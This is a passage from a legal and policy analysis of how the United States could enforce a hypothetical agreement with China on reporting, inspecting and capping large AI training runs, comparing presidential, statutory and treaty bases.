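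The framework under the June order is unpublished, and another government cannot judge how reliable the reports would be without knowing what the developers have agreed to and how easily they can leave.

### Export license conditions

When Commerce grants an export license, it can require the exporter to report where the goods are and who uses them. Breaking a condition violates the export regulations and can lead to fines, prosecution or a ban on further exports. Since 2024 Commerce has also let approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without individual licenses if they file reports and accept visits by US officials.

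A company may accept a condition that Commerce could not have imposed directly. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Critics pointed out that the export statute forbids fees for license applications. But the companies had little reason to object, because the licenses were worth far more to them than a lawsuit. Commerce could similarly demand training reports as a condition of a license, and a court might never consider whether that was lawful.

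License conditions work only on companies that need a license. A developer that trains models in the United States on chips already there generally doesn't need one, so the government has more leverage over chipmakers and cloud companies with data centers abroad.

### False statements

A company that makes a voluntary promise can still face legal action for lying about it, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements to consumers. The Commission usually cannot collect a fine for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that lasts up to twenty years and requires reports and outside assessments. If the company breaks the order, the Commission can seek fines. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the Commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

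Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over false statements that matter to the value of a company's shares. California's SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Knowingly making a false report to a federal agency can be a crime, even if the company had no duty to report.

But breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. If a signatory of the Accord fails to hire an auditor by December 31, nobody can sue on that ground alone unless the signatory never intended to keep its promise. The Commission would have a much better case if the signatory falsely announced in January that it had hired one. The Commission would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about safety testing than for a figure on compute.

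This kind of liability has supported an international arrangement before. European law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, US companies could receive the data if they publicly pledged to follow certain privacy principles. The Commerce Department listed the companies, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken pledge as deception. The European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor in 2020, mainly because of US surveillance. The current version, adopted in 2023, still relies on public pledges. A company that leaves it must delete or return the European data it received, or keep protecting it.

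A similar list for AI would let the US government promise another government that it would record developers' pledges to report training runs and pursue those who lied about them. It could not promise that any particular developer would join. Companies joined Safe Harbor because they wanted European data, so an AI agreement would need to offer developers something comparable.

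## A worked example: a US-China agreement on reporting large training runs

The United States and China have no agreement on reporting training runs, so this example is hypothetical. But on September 23, 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen urged him to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and compared the task with US-Soviet nuclear arms talks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The phrase "formal agreement" does not specify the kind of agreement.

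Trump has since promised "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Published proposals

Researchers have written much more specific plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with seven others. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and five include reports on compute use. Four would ban training runs above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of those four would also require monitoring or a license above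 a lower threshold, either 10^22 or 10^25 operations.

These proposals focus on detecting cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal barriers out of their analysis but warn that these "may bind earlier than technical limits". Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on international rules but say many of their methods would also work for domestic ones. One of the eight plans, *A Narrow Path*, relies on national regulators that could shut down training runs, revoke licenses and prosecute individuals. The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* objects that China's political system has little room for an independent regulator. In the United States, no agency has such powers over AI developers, and only Congress could grant them.

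### The four clauses

Suppose the two governments agree on this text:

1. *Incidents.* Each government promptly notifies the other of serious AI incidents.
2. *Reports.* Developers report each training run above 10^26 operations to their own government, which passes the report to the other.
3. *Inspections.* Inspectors from either country may visit data centers where such runs take place.
4. *Cap.* No training run may exceed 10^27 operations.

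The reporting threshold matches the one in California's SB 53 and in Biden's 2023 order. The cap is the highest in the published plans.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and the cap in about 289 days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about 289 days to reach the reporting threshold.

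These numbers affect how easily a developer could cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by satellite, unless someone deliberately hides them. Detection gets much harder below that size. At the rate in this example, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, a developer using a smaller data center would need most of a year or longer to cross the threshold. Faster chips will shorten that time, and better training methods will let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

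Finding a data center does not reveal what its owner trained there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing rule includes an independent technical way to check a developer's figures or whether it disclosed every run. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States not to sign anything, because the side that cheats would gain an advantage over the side that complies. That is a good argument against the cap but a weaker one against reports, since an honest developer that files a report can still train whatever it likes. The risk of cheating does explain why negotiators would want inspectors.

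### The clauses on four legal footings

The table assumes that the agreement binds the United States. Each cell shows whether the government could carry out the clause over a developer's objection, the main reason, and how certain that answer is.

| Clause | President alone | Existing statute | New act of Congress | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | Yes. Presidents have always exchanged information with other governments. *Very sure.* | Yes. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act may also help officials get facts from developers. *Fairly sure.* | Yes. Congress could also make developers report incidents. *Very sure.* | Yes, even without a statute, because the duty falls on the government. *Very sure.* |
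| Reports | Probably not. There is no practice of it and no penalty. *Fairly sure.* | Possibly. Section 705 covers reports, but they must serve national defense. *Unsure.* | Yes, under Congress's power over commerce. *Very sure.* | With a statute, yes. *Very sure.* Without one, probably not, because the text may not be self-executing and has no penalty. *Fairly sure.* |
| Inspections | No, unless the owner consents. The President has no statute to rely on and the Fourth Amendment applies. *Very sure.* | Probably not. Section 705 allows officials to inspect premises but does not provide for foreign inspectors. *Fairly sure.* | Yes, if owners can contest a demand or inspectors get a warrant. *Fairly sure.* | With a statute, yes, as at chemical plants. *Fairly sure.* Without one, almost certainly not. *Fairly sure.* |
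| Cap | No. The steel seizure case is close to this. *Very sure.* | No. None of the three main statutes covers domestic training in general. *Very sure.* | Probably. Commerce power should be enough, but nobody has tested the constitutional objections. *Fairly sure.* | With a statute, the same as a new act. Without one, probably not. *Fairly sure.* |

The incident clause is the easiest legally, but the government can only pass on what it knows. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to a California state office, and no federal statute requires a similar report to Washington. The two governments would also have to decide who sends and receives the warnings. VOA reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent planned to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how the countries would warn each other and share ways of testing advanced systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*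 finds that no US institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or talking with other governments about AI risk, and that China has a similar problem.

Reports under an existing statute are the hardest case in the table to decide. The outcome depends on whether a judge believes that the Commerce Department wants the figures for defense planning, and on whether the Defense Production Act is still in force, since it could lapse around the time of the Miami summit.

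Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, so a developer that voluntarily let a Chinese inspector tour its data center might break the law unless Commerce had licensed the visit. The President could more easily offer inspections of government-owned computers, though Commerce or another agency would still have to clear what the inspectors saw.

If the cap covered models that the Pentagon trains, it could also fall under the arms control statute and so require a treaty or an act of Congress.

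### A developer refuses to report

Suppose the agreement takes effect and a California developer starts a run on the 100,000-chip cluster. The run passes 10^26 operations after 29 days. The developer declines to report it because the figures would go to Beijing. The Commerce Department demands the report, and the developer sues.

*If the agreement rests on the President's authority alone,* the developer's best argument is that the President has no power to demand the report. It would cite the steel seizure case, and the government would cite *Dames & Moore*. The developer could reply that *Learning Resources* read that case narrowly and that there is no practice of requiring such reports. It would probably win without needing its speech or privacy arguments. The potato ruling would not bind a judge in California but might still persuade one that the government cannot sue without a statute.

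The developer might not need to sue. If the President's order carried no penalty, the developer could ignore the demand, and a judge might dismiss its lawsuit for lack of an injury. An order that threatened the company's federal contracts or export licenses would give the company an injury to sue over. But the threat would also give the government leverage, and the developer might file the report rather than risk losing its contracts or licenses.

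*If Commerce has issued a rule under section 705,* the dispute is about whether the defense purpose is genuine or a pretext for keeping a promise to China. The wording of section 705 gives the President broad discretion, but under *Loper Bright* the judge would decide independently what the section covers. The government would have a slight advantage if it could show that defense officials used the reports, and a bigger one if it had started collecting them before the talks with China. The developer's First and Fourth Amendment objections to reporting a run's total operations would probably fail.

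Even if the developer lost that argument, a court could still order Commerce not to send the report to China if the President had not made the national defense determination that section 705 requires for disclosure. The government would then have the information but could not lawfully share it as promised.

*If Congress has passed a reporting statute,* the developer would have little left but constitutional arguments. It would probably have to report the run's size, date and location. It might successfully challenge a requirement to describe its models' possible future dangers, as companies did in the California climate case. The agreement's legal status could still matter if Congress copied the bank interest rule and required reports only while a qualifying agreement was in force. The developer could then argue that the two governments had signed a political statement that did not qualify,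 and a court would have to apply the tests for a binding agreement to decide whether the developer had to report.

*If the Senate has consented to a treaty but Congress has passed no statute,* the treaty's wording decides the case, as in *Medellín*. The developer would win if the treaty only told the two governments to obtain reports. If the treaty addressed developers directly and the Senate had accepted it as self-executing, the government could ask a judge to order the report, but it would have no penalty to impose if the developer refused. If Congress had passed an implementing statute, a court would treat it much like any other reporting law. The developer could argue that the statute went further than the treaty, but this would not help much, because Congress can regulate AI companies without a treaty.

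Whichever legal basis the government used, a lawsuit would probably take longer than the training. Even *Dames & Moore*, which was exceptionally fast, took nine weeks, while the developer in this example, with a million chips, would reach the threshold of 10^27 operations in 29 days. A late judgment does little harm to a reporting duty because the developer can still report the figures afterwards. But it could defeat a cap, because it could not undo the run, though it might stop the developer from using the model. Congress would therefore have to let an agency or a judge act quickly if it wanted the cap to work.

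### Drafting choices and their costs

Commerce could issue its own reporting rule before the President signs anything, which would strengthen its defense argument and leave the agreement to deal only with sharing. But rules take a long time to write. Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a rule and never finalized it. Congress would also have to keep renewing the Act.

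Negotiators could split the text into two agreements. The President could sign the one on incidents immediately, while the one on reports and inspections would take effect only after each government confirmed that its domestic law was ready. The United States would avoid the kind of breach it committed under the chemical weapons treaty, but reporting would start later. The nuclear inspection protocol took more than ten years from signature to the first company reports, and changes in training methods could make the threshold useless in much less time.

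The reports could be limited to the number of operations, the start date and the location. Such reports would be the hardest for a developer to challenge, but they would reveal very little about how dangerous the model was. Sending China only national totals would further reduce the trade secret problem, but inspectors could not match a total to a particular building.

A more modest agreement would have each government report only large runs by the other country's companies on its own territory. IEEPA is probably enough for this. The agreement would leave out the runs that US developers carry out for themselves at home, which are presumably the ones China most wants to know about.

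Inspections would be easier to defend if American officials visited American data centers, with the owner's consent or a warrant, and gave the results to China. Each country would then have to trust the other's officials. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how either country would check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home.

The threshold needs a way to change. If Congress wrote 10^26 into a statute, developers would know exactly who had to report, but the number could become too high as training methods improved. If Congress let Commerce adjust it, the rule would last longer, but developers could challenge each adjustment. Congress could reduce that risk by saying what evidence would justify a lower threshold.

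The cap has the weakest support under existing law, so leaving it out would improve the chances of the rest of the agreement. But doing so would also remove the part closest to the pause that the 17 senators asked Trump to consider. A promise to negotiate a cap later would keep the subject open without committing either side to much.

The safest choice is to ask Congress to approve the agreement and write the reporting duty, the penalties and the rules on sharing into the same statute. This avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, although opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. Support for a deal does not follow party lines neatly. Semafor quotes James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, in favor of "some kind of international agreement" with China, while Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary" of an AI channel because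 it would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Strict confidentiality rules might partly answer both Blumenthal's objection and the developers', but the more Congress restricted what officials could send, the less China would get in exchange for its own reports.
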